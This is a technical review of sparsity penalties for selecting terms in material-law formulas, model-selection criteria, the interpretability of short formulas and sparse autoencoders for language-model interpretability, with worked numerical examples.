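Rescaling the terms before training isn't enough if the network can rescale them during training. Suppose a signal x passes through two weights in a row, giving the output u·v·x, and the penalty covers only v. Dividing v by 10 and multiplying u by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the L1 penalty to a tenth and the L2 penalty to a hundredth. Training can keep shrinking v this way until either penalty is negligible, without removing any terms. The L0 penalty doesn't change, because it counts nonzero weights and v never reaches zero.

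Exponential terms can avoid the penalty in the same way. When ax is small, w[exp(ax) − 1] is nearly w·a·x, so the data determine the product w·a much better than either w or a alone. The brain-tissue fits include two versions of the exponential of I₂ − 3, the second from a two-term fit in which the other coefficient ended at zero.

| Outer coefficient w | Inner number a | Product wa | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
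| 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.83 | 0.069 |
| 0.250 | 3.186 | 0.80 | 0.063 |

An L1 penalty of strength 0.1 on the outer coefficient alone adds 0.092 to the first version and 0.025 to the second. The second version's total is 0.088, far below the linear term's 0.155. Most of that gap comes from moving size from the outer coefficient into the exponent, which this penalty does not cover.

One L1 run that McCulloch and colleagues report at α = 0.1 ended close to the second version, with w = 0.246 and a = 2.99. The penalty may not have caused this, because the steeper exponential also fits better. But the two versions show a problem with dividing by one-term values. For an exponential, that value could be 0.923 or 0.250, depending on where the one-term fit stopped.

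### Penalising what a term contributes

A penalty can avoid both problems by acting on a term's effect instead of its coefficient. *Discovering uncertainty* does this for its Gaussian constitutive networks, whose coefficients are probability distributions. Its penalty is

α · (√(w₁f₁) + √(w₂f₂) + …)

where w is a coefficient's average and f is the stress that the term produces with a coefficient of 1, integrated over the deformation. Doubling a function and halving its coefficient leaves wf unchanged. Raising the number inside an exponential increases f, so the network gains nothing by moving size there.

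The study fitted a 14-term network to stretching tests on a surgical mesh. With correlated coefficients, the number of terms fell from ten without a penalty to four at α = 0.1. In the network's own form, one of these four terms has an average outer coefficient of about 1.6 million kilopascals and an inner number of 0.0083, while another has an outer coefficient of about 0.3. An L0.5 penalty on the raw coefficients would have been more than 2,000 times as large for the first term as for the second, although both matter to the fit.

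The enormous coefficient can also mislead readers. The inner number is so small that the exponential is practically a square with a coefficient of about 55 kilopascals, and printing it that way would be much clearer. The study did not train the same network with an ordinary L0.5 penalty, so it doesn't show how much the weighting improved the selection.

### The product penalty in CANN-EUCLID

CANN-EUCLID, the method of Alheit and colleagues, learns a material law without stress measurements. It uses the displacements across a sample's surface and the total forces at its edges, and looks for a law under which the internal forces balance. Each term has an inner weight φ, which multiplies the deformation measure, and an outer weight θ, which multiplies the result. The penalty is the average over all terms of

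|θφ|^p

Each term's stress comes from differentiating θ·g(φf) with respect to the deformation. This brings φ out in front, so the stress is θφ times a remaining function, and the product θφ acts like the single coefficient in an ordinary weighted sum. For the two brain-tissue exponentials above, θφ is 0.83 and 0.80, so a penalty on the product treats them almost alike.

Penalizing θφ doesn't completely prevent a term from contributing a large stress while its penalty stays small. After θφ is factored out, an exponential term still contains exp(φf), which can grow large. With inputs rescaled to a maximum of 1 and φ = 3, this factor multiplies the stress at the largest deformation by about 20. The integrated stress in *Discovering uncertainty* includes this factor, but θφ does not.

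Alheit and colleagues set p to 0.25 and trained in three stages of 4,000 passes each:

1. Train without the penalty. A power below 1 pushes hardest on small coefficients, so a term that happened to start small could otherwise vanish before it had a chance to adjust.
2. Add the penalty. Afterwards, keep only the terms that supply on average more than 0.01 per cent of the stored energy.
3. Train the surviving terms again without the penalty.

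The program keeps the weights from becoming negative by computing each one as log(1 + eˣ), where x can be any real number. This expression is never exactly zero, so the cut-off in the second stage is unavoidable.

The tests used simulated data from 12 known laws. The network's own terms could express four of them, and the method recovered the right terms with nearly exact coefficients for all four, including two with exponentials. For three of the other eight, it returned the same two terms even though the laws were different. All 12 tests used the product penalty, so they show that the whole procedure works but not how much the product penalty contributes.

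### When an L2 penalty removes terms

Penalising the two weights separately has a surprising effect. Write a coefficient as w = uv and put an L2 penalty on both factors. Since

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|uv|

the sum can never be below 2|w|, and it equals 2|w| when the factors have the same size, √|w|. Many pairs of factors give the same w and therefore the same fit, so the lowest total always uses the balanced pair. Minimising

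(uv − z)² + (α/2)(u² + v²)

is then the same problem as minimising (w − z)² + α|w|. The L2 penalty on the factors is an L1 penalty on their product.

With α = 2 and z = 3, the solution is u = v = 1.41, so w = uv = 2, the same value soft thresholding gives. An ordinary L2 penalty of the same strength on a single weight gives w = 1. With z = 0.5, the factored version gives w = 0, while ordinary L2 gives w = 0.17.

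The total along the balanced line u = v = t shows where the zero comes from:

z² + (α − 2z)t² + t⁴

For small t, the penalty and the reduction in error are both approximately proportional to t². If z is below α/2, the penalty is larger, so the total of error and penalty rises from t = 0 and the term vanishes. If z is above α/2, the total falls at first and the term stays. A single weight behaves differently because the error at first falls in proportion to w, while the penalty rises only in proportion to w².

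Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, used this identity to compute L1 solutions. With v fixed, finding the best u is ordinary ridge regression, and vice versa, so the method alternates between updating u and v. In the example with z = 3, starting from v = 1, the product uv is 1.5, 2.08, 1.97 and 2.01 after the first four updates and converges to 2.

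Hoff compared the factored method with coordinate descent, a standard L1 method that updates one coefficient at a time, on 100 simulated data sets with 100 candidate terms. Both reached practically the same solutions, but the factored method took a median of 16 rounds and coordinate descent took 29. When the candidate terms were correlated, as they are in material laws, the medians rose to 35 for the factored method and 192 for coordinate descent. In an informal timing on the uncorrelated data, the factored method took 0.96 seconds for all 100 data sets and coordinate descent took 3.40, though the gap would probably narrow somewhat in a faster programming language than R.

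### Gradient descent on the factors

The factored objective has no corner at zero, so ordinary gradient descent works on it. With z = 0.5, α = 2 and a step size of 0.01, training directly on L1 made the weight jump back and forth across zero. With the same settings, the product of two factors shrinks smoothly. Once the product is small, it shrinks by about 2 per cent per step, so after another 1,000 steps only about two billionths of that small value remains.

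Ziyin and Wang built their method, spred, on this. In the linear test where direct training on L1 never gave a sparse solution, spred matched the exact answer at every penalty strength. In principle, spred needs no cut-off, but stopping training early and deleting products below a small cut-off saves time. Ziyin and Wang suggest 0.000001 for linear models and 0.001 for neural networks. The extra factors at most double the computation needed for training, and in one image-recognition network they added less than 5 per cent to the time per step.

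Splitting every weight into a product of two factors, u and v, adds no local minima except equally good copies of those in the L1 problem. Hoff proved that each local minimum of the factored problem gives a local minimum of the L1 problem. Ziyin and Wang proved the converse too, for any differentiable fitting error, convex or not. The copies arise because (u, v) and (−u, −v) have the same product. Ziyin and Wang also showed that saddle points are no harder to leave than in the original problem.

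The method therefore keeps any local minima the L1 problem has. On the eight-term network with exponentials, runs could still end with different terms. The method also keeps L1's shrinkage and dependence on units. For the brain-tissue terms, the smallest possible sum of squared factors is 39.2 for the squared term and 1.68 for the linear term, the same ratio as under L1.

### More factors give lower powers

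Splitting a coefficient into D factors extends the result. For a given product, the sum of the squared factors is smallest when all have the same size, |w|^(1/D), and it then equals

D · |w|^(2/D)

If a coefficient w is the product of three factors, an L2 penalty on each factor acts as a penalty on |w|^⅔. With four factors, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 4√|w|, so an L2 penalty of strength α/4 on each factor is equivalent to an L0.5 penalty of strength α on w. With α = 1.09 and z = 3, each factor settles at about 1.30 and their product at 2.84, which is also the value that half thresholding gives. Hoff also proved this general version.

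Using four factors removes the infinite slope of L0.5 without a smoothing constant, but training can still get stuck at zero. If all four factors equal a small number t, the penalty grows in proportion to t², while the fitting error falls only in proportion to t⁴. In the example, training goes to zero whenever the factors start equal and below about 0.3. Neural networks often start with smaller weights than that, and four factors of 0.1 multiply to only 0.0001. The starting values therefore need more care than with two factors, where training always moves away from zero if z is large enough.

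In Hoff's linear simulations, the four-factor method, reweighted L1 and repeated ridge regression found L0.5 solutions of nearly equal quality. Local minima had more effect when the outcome was yes or no instead of a number, and the totals differed by at least 1 per cent in 18 of 100 data sets. The four-factor method found a lower total than reweighted L1 in 60 data sets and than repeated ridge regression in 88. Despite these differences, the coefficients were equally accurate on average under all three methods.

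### Which weights the penalty covers

Constitutive networks contain factored weights by design. In the original form of the eight-term network, every term has an inner and an outer weight. In the two linear terms and the two squared terms, these weights multiply, as in u·v·(I₁ − 3). McCulloch and colleagues merged each such pair into one coefficient, which left 12 parameters to train instead of 16. Their finding that L2 keeps three of these four terms depends on that choice. If they had left the pairs separate and put an L2 penalty on both weights, the penalty would have acted on those four terms as L1 does.

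For the two interchangeable terms in simple shear, w₁ and w₅ must add up to 2. L2 on merged coefficients is smallest when the two are equal, so it keeps both terms. L2 on two factors per coefficient is 4 for every split. L2 on four factors per coefficient is smallest when one coefficient is 2 and the other is 0, so it deletes one term.

The same reasoning applies to the other penalties. For a non-zero coefficient, the smallest possible penalty is:

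| Penalty on each weight | One weight | Two multiplied weights | Four multiplied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | w² | 2\|w\| | 4√\|w\| |
| L1 | \|w\| | 2√\|w\| | 4\|w\|^(1/4) |
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the earlier equation learner example, an L1 penalty on two multiplied weights made u = v = 0 a local minimum. This happens because, as the L1 row shows, the penalty is L0.5 on their product, and an L0.5 penalty creates a local minimum at zero for every term. An equation learner's layers can therefore make a convex penalty non-convex, even where its units pass signals on unchanged.

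Units that transform their input change the power in the penalty again. A squaring unit computes v(ux)² = u²v·x², so its overall weight is w = u²v, and the smallest L2 penalty on u and v that gives this weight is 1.89|w|^(2/3). An exponential unit has no exact equivalent. An L2 penalty on both of its parameters would be 1.66 for the first brain-tissue version and 10.2 for the second, so it would favour the first, which has a flatter curve, although the steeper second curve fits better.

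Two programs that both use an L2 penalty can select different terms from the same library, because the penalty's effect depends on which weights it covers, how many of those weights are multiplied together to form each coefficient, and how the program scaled the terms.

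## Choosing the penalty strength and judging the resulting formula

After choosing a penalty and a scale for the terms, a researcher has to decide how strong to make the penalty, or how many terms to allow. They can't decide this from the error on the training data, because allowing more terms never makes the best fit to that data worse.

A useful first step is to refit each formula without a penalty and plot the error against the number of terms. The curve usually drops steeply and then flattens. For the brain tissue, the error falls from about 0.67 with no terms to 0.059 with one and 0.033 with two. According to *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms with Model Selection*, researchers in material modelling have often picked a formula from such a curve by eye.

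A more repeatable rule is to set a tolerance and take the shortest formula whose error lies within it. On the brain data, a tolerance of 0.06 selects the one-term formula and 0.05 selects the two-term formula. The tolerance is easiest to defend when it is based on the measurements, for example on how much repeated tests of the same material differ.

### AIC and BIC

Two statistical criteria replace the tolerance with a fixed charge for each term:

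AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared differences between prediction and measurement, and k is the number of terms (strictly, of fitted numbers). The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a formula will predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates which formula is most probable given the data. Lower values are better for both. BIC adds ln(n) per term and AIC adds 2, so BIC penalizes each term more when there are at least eight measurements.

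Suppose 100 measurements give the following results.

| Terms | RSS | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −389.2 | −386.6 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −456.5 | −451.3 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −457.6 | −449.7 |
| 4 | 0.965 | −456.1 | −445.7 |

AIC selects three terms and BIC selects two. The third term lowers n · ln(RSS/n) by 3.05, which is more than the 2 that AIC adds for each extra term but less than the 4.61 that BIC adds.

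AIC and BIC both act as L0 penalties. If the noise has variance σ² and the fitting error is averaged over n measurements, AIC corresponds roughly to a penalty strength of α = 2σ²/n and BIC to α = σ² · ln(n)/n. For uncorrelated terms, AIC then keeps any coefficient more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. With 100 measurements, the limit under BIC is 2.15. Noise alone pushes a false term past the AIC limit in 16 per cent of cases and past the BIC limit in 3 per cent. With ten false candidates, the chance that at least one enters the formula is 82 per cent under AIC and 28 per cent under BIC.

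Unlike AIC's limit, which is fixed, BIC's limit rises with n, so BIC's share of false terms falls towards zero. If the true formula is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the data grow.

AIC and BIC also penalize the numbers inside exponentials. The best-fitting pair of brain-tissue terms had two such numbers, and the plain pair, which had none, fitted almost as well. With 51 measurements, the exponentials lower n · ln(RSS/n) by about 1 at most, while the two extra numbers add 4 to AIC and 7.9 to BIC. The plain pair is therefore better on both criteria.

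In this form, both criteria assume independent errors of equal variance, but errors along one smooth stress curve are not independent. A formula that underestimates the stress at one point usually underestimates it at the next. Recording ten times as many points along the same curves would therefore add almost no new information, yet it would make the differences in n · ln(RSS/n) between formulas about ten times larger. The penalty per term would hardly change, so both criteria would favour longer formulas.

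### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates the prediction error directly:

1. Split the data at random into K parts, usually between 5 and 10.
2. For each α, fit the formula to all parts but one and measure its error on the part left out.
3. Repeat until each part has been left out once, and average the errors.
4. Take the α with the lowest average and fit the formula to all the data.

Statisticians often prefer the shortest formula whose average error lies within one standard error of the lowest, which is the tolerance rule again.

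Random splitting has the same weakness on smooth curves as AIC and BIC, because each point left out lies between two points that the formula has already fitted. Leaving out a whole specimen or a whole kind of test is a harder check, for example fitting the formula to tension and compression data and then predicting shear.

Under L1, cross-validation tends to keep too many terms, because an α large enough to remove every false term also shrinks the coefficients of the true ones, which increases prediction error.

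Refitting the surviving terms before measuring the error can reverse the ranking of thresholds. In the earlier example with one true term and ten false ones, L1 predicted best with a threshold of 0.68. After refitting, the four false terms that survive this threshold return to their full size and the squared errors add up to 2.94, while a threshold of 1 leaves no error. The refit has to happen in step 2, before measuring the formula's error on the left-out data.

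Urrea-Quintero and colleagues compared nine procedures, and their results fit this explanation, although the relevant failures are few. Apart from the LARS failures on noiseless data, the procedures chose the wrong terms only three times on artificial data. Each time, an L1 method was used with cross-validation at 10 per cent noise, and the formula kept one false term. Using AIC or BIC on the same searches gave the right formula, as did cross-validation with matching pursuit, which doesn't shrink coefficients.

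### Penalising whole functions

Even when the data have no noise, the model that predicts best can be unreadable. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity*, a November 2026 paper by Geisler, Jailin and Baranger, gives an example. Its networks add up products of one-variable functions, such as a(I₁)·b(I₂). Each product is called a mode, and a small network learns each function.

The L1 penalty acts on one number per function, its amplitude, and a proximal step sets small amplitudes to exactly zero. A function with zero amplitude becomes a constant factor of 1 and drops out. In the first test, the network had 640 trainable numbers but only ten amplitudes, so the penalty applied to whole functions rather than individual weights. The program also rescales the weights in the layer before each amplitude to a fixed total size. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking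 the amplitudes and enlarging those weights to compensate.

The test data came from a law with two terms, 0.5(I₁ − 3)² + 0.2(I₂ − 3). Geisler and colleagues trained networks at three penalty strengths and used the same strengths to penalize modes that mix I₁ and I₂. The errors are averages over three runs.

| Strength | Modes left | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, all mixing I₁ and I₂ | 0.13% | 0.26% |
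| 0.001 | 3, none mixing them | 0.44% | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54% | 1.4% |

Choosing by test error would select the first network, even though it obscures the simple structure of the law. The middle penalty strength gave one function of I₁ and two of I₂. A pruning step, which deletes the weaker of two modes that depend on the same variables, then removed one of the I₂ functions, leaving the correct two functions.

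### Would the same terms survive again?

Repeating the whole selection with new starting weights or new data shows how far the surviving terms depend on chance. If the terms change with the starting weights, training has stopped at different local minima, and the run with the lowest total loss is the one to keep. If they change with the data, the measurements don't determine them, and better optimisation won't help.

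Geisler and colleagues found that networks with enough hidden units and more than about 30 data points for each kind of loading reached the right structure from different random starts. At noise levels of 5 per cent and above, some of the five runs at each level ended with a single mode that mixed both variables. One such network, at 10 per cent noise, fitted the training data reasonably well but had a test error of 1.4 per cent.

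Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned repetition into a formal method, stability selection, in 2010:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Run the selection on that half and note which terms survive.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate how often each term survives.
4. Keep the terms that survive in more than a share π of the runs, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

They proved that the expected number of false terms is at most q²/[(2π − 1)m], where q is the average number of terms per run and m is the number of candidates. With 32 candidates, three terms per run and π = 0.9, the limit is 0.35. With eight candidates it is 1.4, a weak guarantee for a three-term formula. The proof also assumes that every false term is equally likely to be selected, which is hardly true of the strongly correlated terms in a material law.

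If runs alternate between two interchangeable terms, as they did between a linear term and its exponential on brain tissue, each term may survive only half the time and miss the cut-off, even though nearly every run keeps one of them. Counting the pair as one candidate avoids this. It is also better to draw whole specimens than single points, since all the points from one specimen share that specimen's peculiarities.

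Tests outside the training range add evidence because two formulas that agree on the measured curves often differ beyond them. A failure there is stronger evidence against a formula built from fixed functions than against a network that learns its functions freely. Geisler and colleagues' network made its largest error at I₁ values beyond the training data, even when it had the right structure.

### Does a shorter formula help its reader?

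All of these checks concern whether the terms are right. People also want short formulas because they expect to understand them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of understanding that are relevant to sparsity. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, coefficient and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

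Removing terms clearly helps with simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classes the search for short formulas as an attempt at it. Lipton notes that no type of model is automatically simulatable, since a linear model with enough terms is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Decomposability is less certain, because a coefficient's meaning can depend on which other terms are present. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Similarly, in the brain-tissue fits, (I₂ − 3) has a coefficient of 0.84 when it is the only term, which implies a shear stiffness at rest of 1.68 kilopascals. When its square is added, the coefficient falls to 0.406 and the stiffness to 0.81 kilopascals. A reader who treats the coefficient as a property of the tissue will therefore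 get a different value depending on the penalty.

The number of terms is also a crude measure of how hard a formula is to follow. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers to questions about 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs, or for the right graph. Others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it stays bounded. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the resulting score, in per cent:

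79.1 − 0.2 · (symbols) − 0.5 · (operations) − 3.4 · (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 · (direct nestings of these)

In this model, adding another linear term w·x lowers the predicted score by 1.8 points. Putting a variable inside a sine lowers it by 4.1, and wrapping a second such function directly around the first lowers it by 8.6, nearly as much as adding five linear terms. The plain two-term formula for brain tissue would score about 75 and the version with two exponentials about 64, although an L0 penalty on the terms treats them alike. The survey contained no exponentials, so this comparison extrapolates somewhat beyond the survey data. The model also explains only about half of the variation in the scores, but it gives a good reason to penalise nested functions more than plain terms.

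### People using models with two or eight features

Understanding a model does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. In each group, half could see the coefficients and half saw only the prediction. For ordinary apartments, all four conditions showed the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

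In the first two experiments, seeing the two-feature model with its coefficients made people much better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001). But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better to follow the model exactly.

The results were more surprising for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models badly overpriced at about $1.5 million. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients hardly corrected the mistake, estimating $1.48 million on average.

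| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first gave their own estimates | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Two features only, some people warned of the unusual layout | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people busy with the coefficients may not notice that the apartment is odd. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and predicting prices, which fits this explanation. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but it favours sparsity in one respect, since showing two coefficients did less harm than showing eight.

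The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task, so the results may not apply to an engineer who spends a week with a material law. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with such engineers.

A short list of terms can also mislead if the terms don't mean what their names suggest. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied image classifiers that first score named concepts and then classify the image from a few of them. They tried L1, a relaxed L0 penalty and a third, probabilistic method. The networks could be sparse and accurate while relying on concepts that weren't in the image. They therefore proposed a score that combines sparsity, accuracy and the share of active concepts that are present in the image. In their human study, this score tracked people's trust better than the standard measures did. A formula has the same problem when one false term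 stands in for two true ones.

### When several short formulas fit

The strongest reason to doubt a surviving term is that another formula of the same length may fit about as well without it. The two four-term laws for rubber both fitted almost perfectly but shared only two terms. Geisler and colleagues write that the interpretability of their own networks "should not be understood as uniqueness". They advise readers to treat the selected terms as a compact description that the data support, not as the only possible set of physical mechanisms behind the data.

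In one of their tests, for example, the true law contained a separate term for changes in volume, (J − 1)², where J is the volume ratio. The trained network had the right number of modes, but it put the part of this term that describes compression into the two modes meant for changes of shape. The error in the total energy was only 2.6 per cent, but someone reading the modes one at a time would have wrongly attributed the resistance to compression to the mechanisms that resist changes of shape.

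A surviving term is therefore stronger evidence when the best formula containing it fits much better than the best formula of the same length without it. On brain tissue, the I₂ terms all fit better than the I₁ terms, which is fair evidence that I₂ matters in a one-term law, but the I₂ terms differed too little from each other to show much about which function of I₂ is right.

Defenders of short formulas can accept all this and reply that a short formula is valuable because it is easy to prove wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on this themselves. Their two-feature model was

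price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

and the first coefficient told them at once that extra bathrooms in a small apartment would break it. They note that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. In the same way, Geisler and colleagues found a kink at I₂ ≈ 6 in one of the curves their network had learned from noisy data, and suggest using such oddities to plan further experiments. The kink is close to the largest I₂ that their tension data reached, so it may well come from the gap in the data. The people in the pricing experiments didn't get this benefit from seeing the coefficients, probably because they were using the model and not looking for its faults.

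Short formulas also make it easy to calculate which experiment would distinguish between two candidate laws. For example, two of the one-term laws for brain tissue are 0.84(I₂ − 3) and 0.250[exp(3.186(I₂ − 3)) − 1]. At a shear of 0.2, the largest in the data, they predict similar stresses of 0.34 and 0.36 kilopascals, but at a shear of 0.5 they predict 0.84 and 1.77 kilopascals. If the tissue can be sheared that far without damage, a single test would rule out at least one of them.

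## Sparsity penalties in language-model interpretability

A language model has millions or billions of weights, and no penalty will reduce it to a formula of a few terms. Researchers who want to understand one usually settle for a description that may have thousands of parts, only a few of which matter for any given piece of text. They choose among the same penalties, but usually apply them to the activity of the parts, the network's own weights or the importance of components, rather than to the coefficients of a formula.

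### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, the activation vector, which has 512 entries in one small model. The usual account is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. There are more concepts than entries, so a single entry contributes to many unrelated concepts and is hard to interpret.

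A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), y = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction, and the matching entry of f is its strength for this token. Researchers call a direction and its strength a feature, and the feature is active when its strength is above zero. The original version minimises

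‖y − x‖²/d + α · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where d is the number of entries in x. Since strengths are never negative, the bracket is an L1 penalty.

For one token, this is an L1 regression with the strengths as coefficients and the directions as candidate terms. But the strengths change with every token, and the directions must be learned too. As with factored weights, training could lower the penalty without making more strengths zero, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained autoencoders for the model Llama-3.1-8B, resets the lengths after every batch for this reason.

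### L1 and suppressed features

An autoencoder trained with L1 reports features as weaker than they are. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked this out for a feature of true strength g that does not overlap with any other. The autoencoder learns the strength

g − αd/2

and drops the feature if g is below αd/2. This is soft thresholding again. Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on Pythia-70m, a small language model, with α = 0.002 and d = 512. By the formula, every feature should lose 0.51, so one of strength 5 comes out as 4.49 and one of strength 0.5 never appears. In five of the six layers, the reconstructed vectors were on average only 84 to 89 per cent as long as the originals.

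The shrinkage matters when researchers put the reconstruction back into the language model to test whether the features capture what the model uses. In an earlier experiment on one layer of the same model, putting the reconstruction back raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Wright and Sharkey tried the remedy that works for formulas, retraining without the penalty. They froze the encoder, gave each feature an adjustable scale and retrained the decoder. This reduced the reconstruction error by 9 per cent and the increase in perplexity by 24 per cent. When they also retrained the encoder, many more features became active, because features are selected separately for each token and, without a penalty, nothing keeps their number low. This doesn't happen with formulas, because deleted terms stay deleted during refitting.

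Soft thresholding explains only part of the suppression. Under the formula, a feature's frequency should not matter, but in the layer that Wright and Sharkey examined closely, frequent features needed considerably more correction than rare ones. Retraining the decoder also left a gap in most layers, perhaps because the encoder had missed some features altogether.

### From L1 to counting

Three designs from 2024 avoid the shrinkage during training. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) keeps L1 but applies it only to deciding whether a feature is active. A separate calculation without the penalty sets the feature's strength. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features to reconstruct activations comparably well.

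*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced the TopK autoencoder, which is trained to minimise only the reconstruction error, with no penalty. For each token, it keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero. This applies subset selection's limit on the number of terms to each token separately. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* loosens the limit so that k is the average number of features per token across a batch, which lets a complicated token use more features than a simple one.

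The JumpReLU autoencoder from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature its own trainable threshold. It uses hard thresholding, setting strengths below the threshold to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the loss as the squared error plus a constant times the number of active features, which is an explicit L0 penalty. The count has no useful slope, so the program computes its outputs with the real jump but substitutes an artificial slope when it updates the thresholds. Hard-concrete gates handle the same problem with random draws. On the model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU gave more accurate reconstructions at a given number of active features than the gated and TopK versions. *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* notes that a gated autoencoder reduces to JumpReLU when its two calculations share their weights.

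The table shows how the methods differ on two tokens, each with four candidate features. Its column headings give the strengths that would fit best without any penalty.

| Method | Token A: 3, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 | Token B: 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, threshold 1 | 2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
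| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

Controlling the number of active features directly (L0) has since become the usual choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies how language models reason, uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes.

### The wrong number of active features

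In language-model interpretability, "L0" usually means the average number of features active per token. Researchers had mostly treated this number as a free choice between a simpler description with fewer features and a more accurate one with more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that choosing the wrong number can make the learned features themselves worse, even when their activations aren't shrunk.

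They built artificial activation vectors from known features to check what an autoencoder had learned. One test used five features, with two active on average, and one of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of 2 active latents learned all five correctly. With an average of 1.8, the directions for the other four features each included some of the feature they tended to occur with, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, those directions included a negative amount of that feature.

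An autoencoder that is allowed too few features per token can reduce its error by mixing concepts that occur together. Suppose it may use one feature per token, and the text often contains concepts a and b together, each at strength 1 and with directions at right angles. With the correct directions, the autoencoder can represent only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the direction for b is tilted slightly, to 0.995 of b plus 0.1 of a, the error on tokens with both concepts falls to 0.80, while the error on tokens with b alone rises only from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the total error unless b occurs alone about 20 times as often as it occurs with a. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved more generally that if the permitted number of features per token is below the true number, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error.

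The L0 penalty led to a similar error with formulas, selecting the mixture x₃ alone when the penalty was too strong to keep two terms. That error required the mixture to be in the library already, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions and so can always create a mixture.

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An autoencoder restricted to 5 active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same restriction had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting error against the number of active features, which would lead them to reject the correct one here. Allowing 18 active features also produced mixtures, but many features stayed correct, whereas allowing only 5 degraded every feature.

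The starting number of active features also mattered. An autoencoder that started with 20 active features and went down to 11 during training learned the right features, but one that started with 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones, apparently because it was stuck in a local minimum.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the evidence there is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and tested how well a few features could predict labels in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at around 200 active features per token. Many publicly available autoencoders have fewer than 100, which suggests they are too sparse.

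The researchers also propose a check that needs no labels, the average similarity between pairs of directions, because mixing makes directions more alike. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true number of active features. On one layer of Gemma it was almost flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out numbers that are far too low than at finding the best one. A single number may not suit every feature, since at 750 active features some features in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU has an advantage here because each feature has its own threshold. In the artificial data, it ended close to the true number over a wide range of penalty strengths.

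*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the same kind of mixing in autoencoders that have too few features in total. It suggests that this mixing is one of the main reasons autoencoders do worse than methods trained on labelled examples.

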